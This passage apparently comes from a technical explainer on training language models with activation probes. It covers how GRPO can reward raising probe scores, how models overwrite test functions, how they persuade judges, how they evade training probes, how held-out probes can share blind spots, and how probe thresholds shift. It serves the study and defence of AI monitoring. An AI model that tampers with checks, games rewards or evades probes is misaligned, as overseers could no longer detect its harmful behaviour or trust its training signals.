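On hard problems, GRPO can undo the limit. Suppose all four answers in a group are wrong, and the probe scores two at 1 and two at 0. The rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0. Dividing by the standard deviation turns them into advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, so the model is trained at full strength to get high probe scores. Yeung and Ramaswamy avoided this by using an algorithm that subtracts the mean reward of the other responses but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of about ±0.07. Setting v to 0 for every wrong answer would also work, because all four rewards would then be zero.

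The model must also be unable to tamper with the check. In Wong and colleagues' coding environment, a model could overwrite the function that ran the tests, so a hack would have v = 1 and the probe would be the only protection left. For properties such as deception, there may be no check. Judges like those used by Prasad and colleagues can substitute for one, but a model can learn to persuade them.

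Yeung and Ramaswamy also propose a more cautious use of the probe, which they have not yet tested. The reward would come from the checker alone, and the algorithm would subtract the mean probe score of the other responses as a baseline. This could reduce noise without giving the model an incentive to raise its probe score. But the probe would then add no training signal beyond what the checker provides.

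### Held-out probes and shared blind spots

A held-out probe gives the developer a second reading that training never used, though it doesn't prevent evasion. If the training probe stops firing but the held-out probe still fires, the model has probably learned to evade the training probe without dropping the behaviour.

The method fails if the probes make the same mistakes. Suppose the training probe and a held-out probe each miss 100 of 1,000 harmful responses. If their errors are independent, the held-out probe catches 90 of the 100 responses that the training probe misses. If they mostly miss the same responses, it might catch only 20.

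The overall miss rate is 10% in both cases, but training favours responses that the training probe misses. If the model ends up writing only responses like those 100, the held-out probe still catches 90% of them in the first case but only 20% in the second.

A developer can measure this overlap before training by collecting harmful responses that the training probe misses and running the held-out probe on them at the threshold planned for monitoring. After training, people or a separate judge need to label a sample of the model's new responses, since the probes can't be used to find harmful responses that they all miss. Running the probes on the original model's activations on the same responses shows whether new text or changed activations caused the misses.

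Comparing the probes' weights cannot replace this test, because two probes with perpendicular weights can still agree on every activation. For example, if every activation has the form (t, t), probes with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give it a score of t. Wehner and Fritz argue that their probes' low cosine similarity makes shared failures less likely, which is reasonable when activations shift along one probe's direction. Held-out probes are more likely to fail separately if the developer fits them on different datasets and at different layers.

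The developer must also not base decisions on the held-out probes. Repeating training until a held-out probe stops firing, or using it to choose among checkpoints, selects for models that evade the probe.

### A shifted threshold or a lost signal?

Even a probe that isn't used in training can start to misclassify examples afterwards. The remedy depends on whether the probe no longer ranks examples correctly or only needs a new threshold. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) shows the difference in reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The probe read activations at the last token of the prompt and predicted whether the model could derive the answer, and a positive score meant yes. Because it read only the prompt, nothing the model wrote could affect its score.

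In ten runs that collapsed, the probe's average score was between +22 and +27 for questions with a derivable answer and between +2 and +13 for questions without one. At the original threshold of zero, the probe would have labelled a typical unanswerable question as answerable. It still ranked the questions well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99.

A developer who checked both the alarms and the AUROC on labelled examples from the trained model would see that this probe needed only a higher threshold. If the AUROC had also fallen, the developer would have to fit a new probe.
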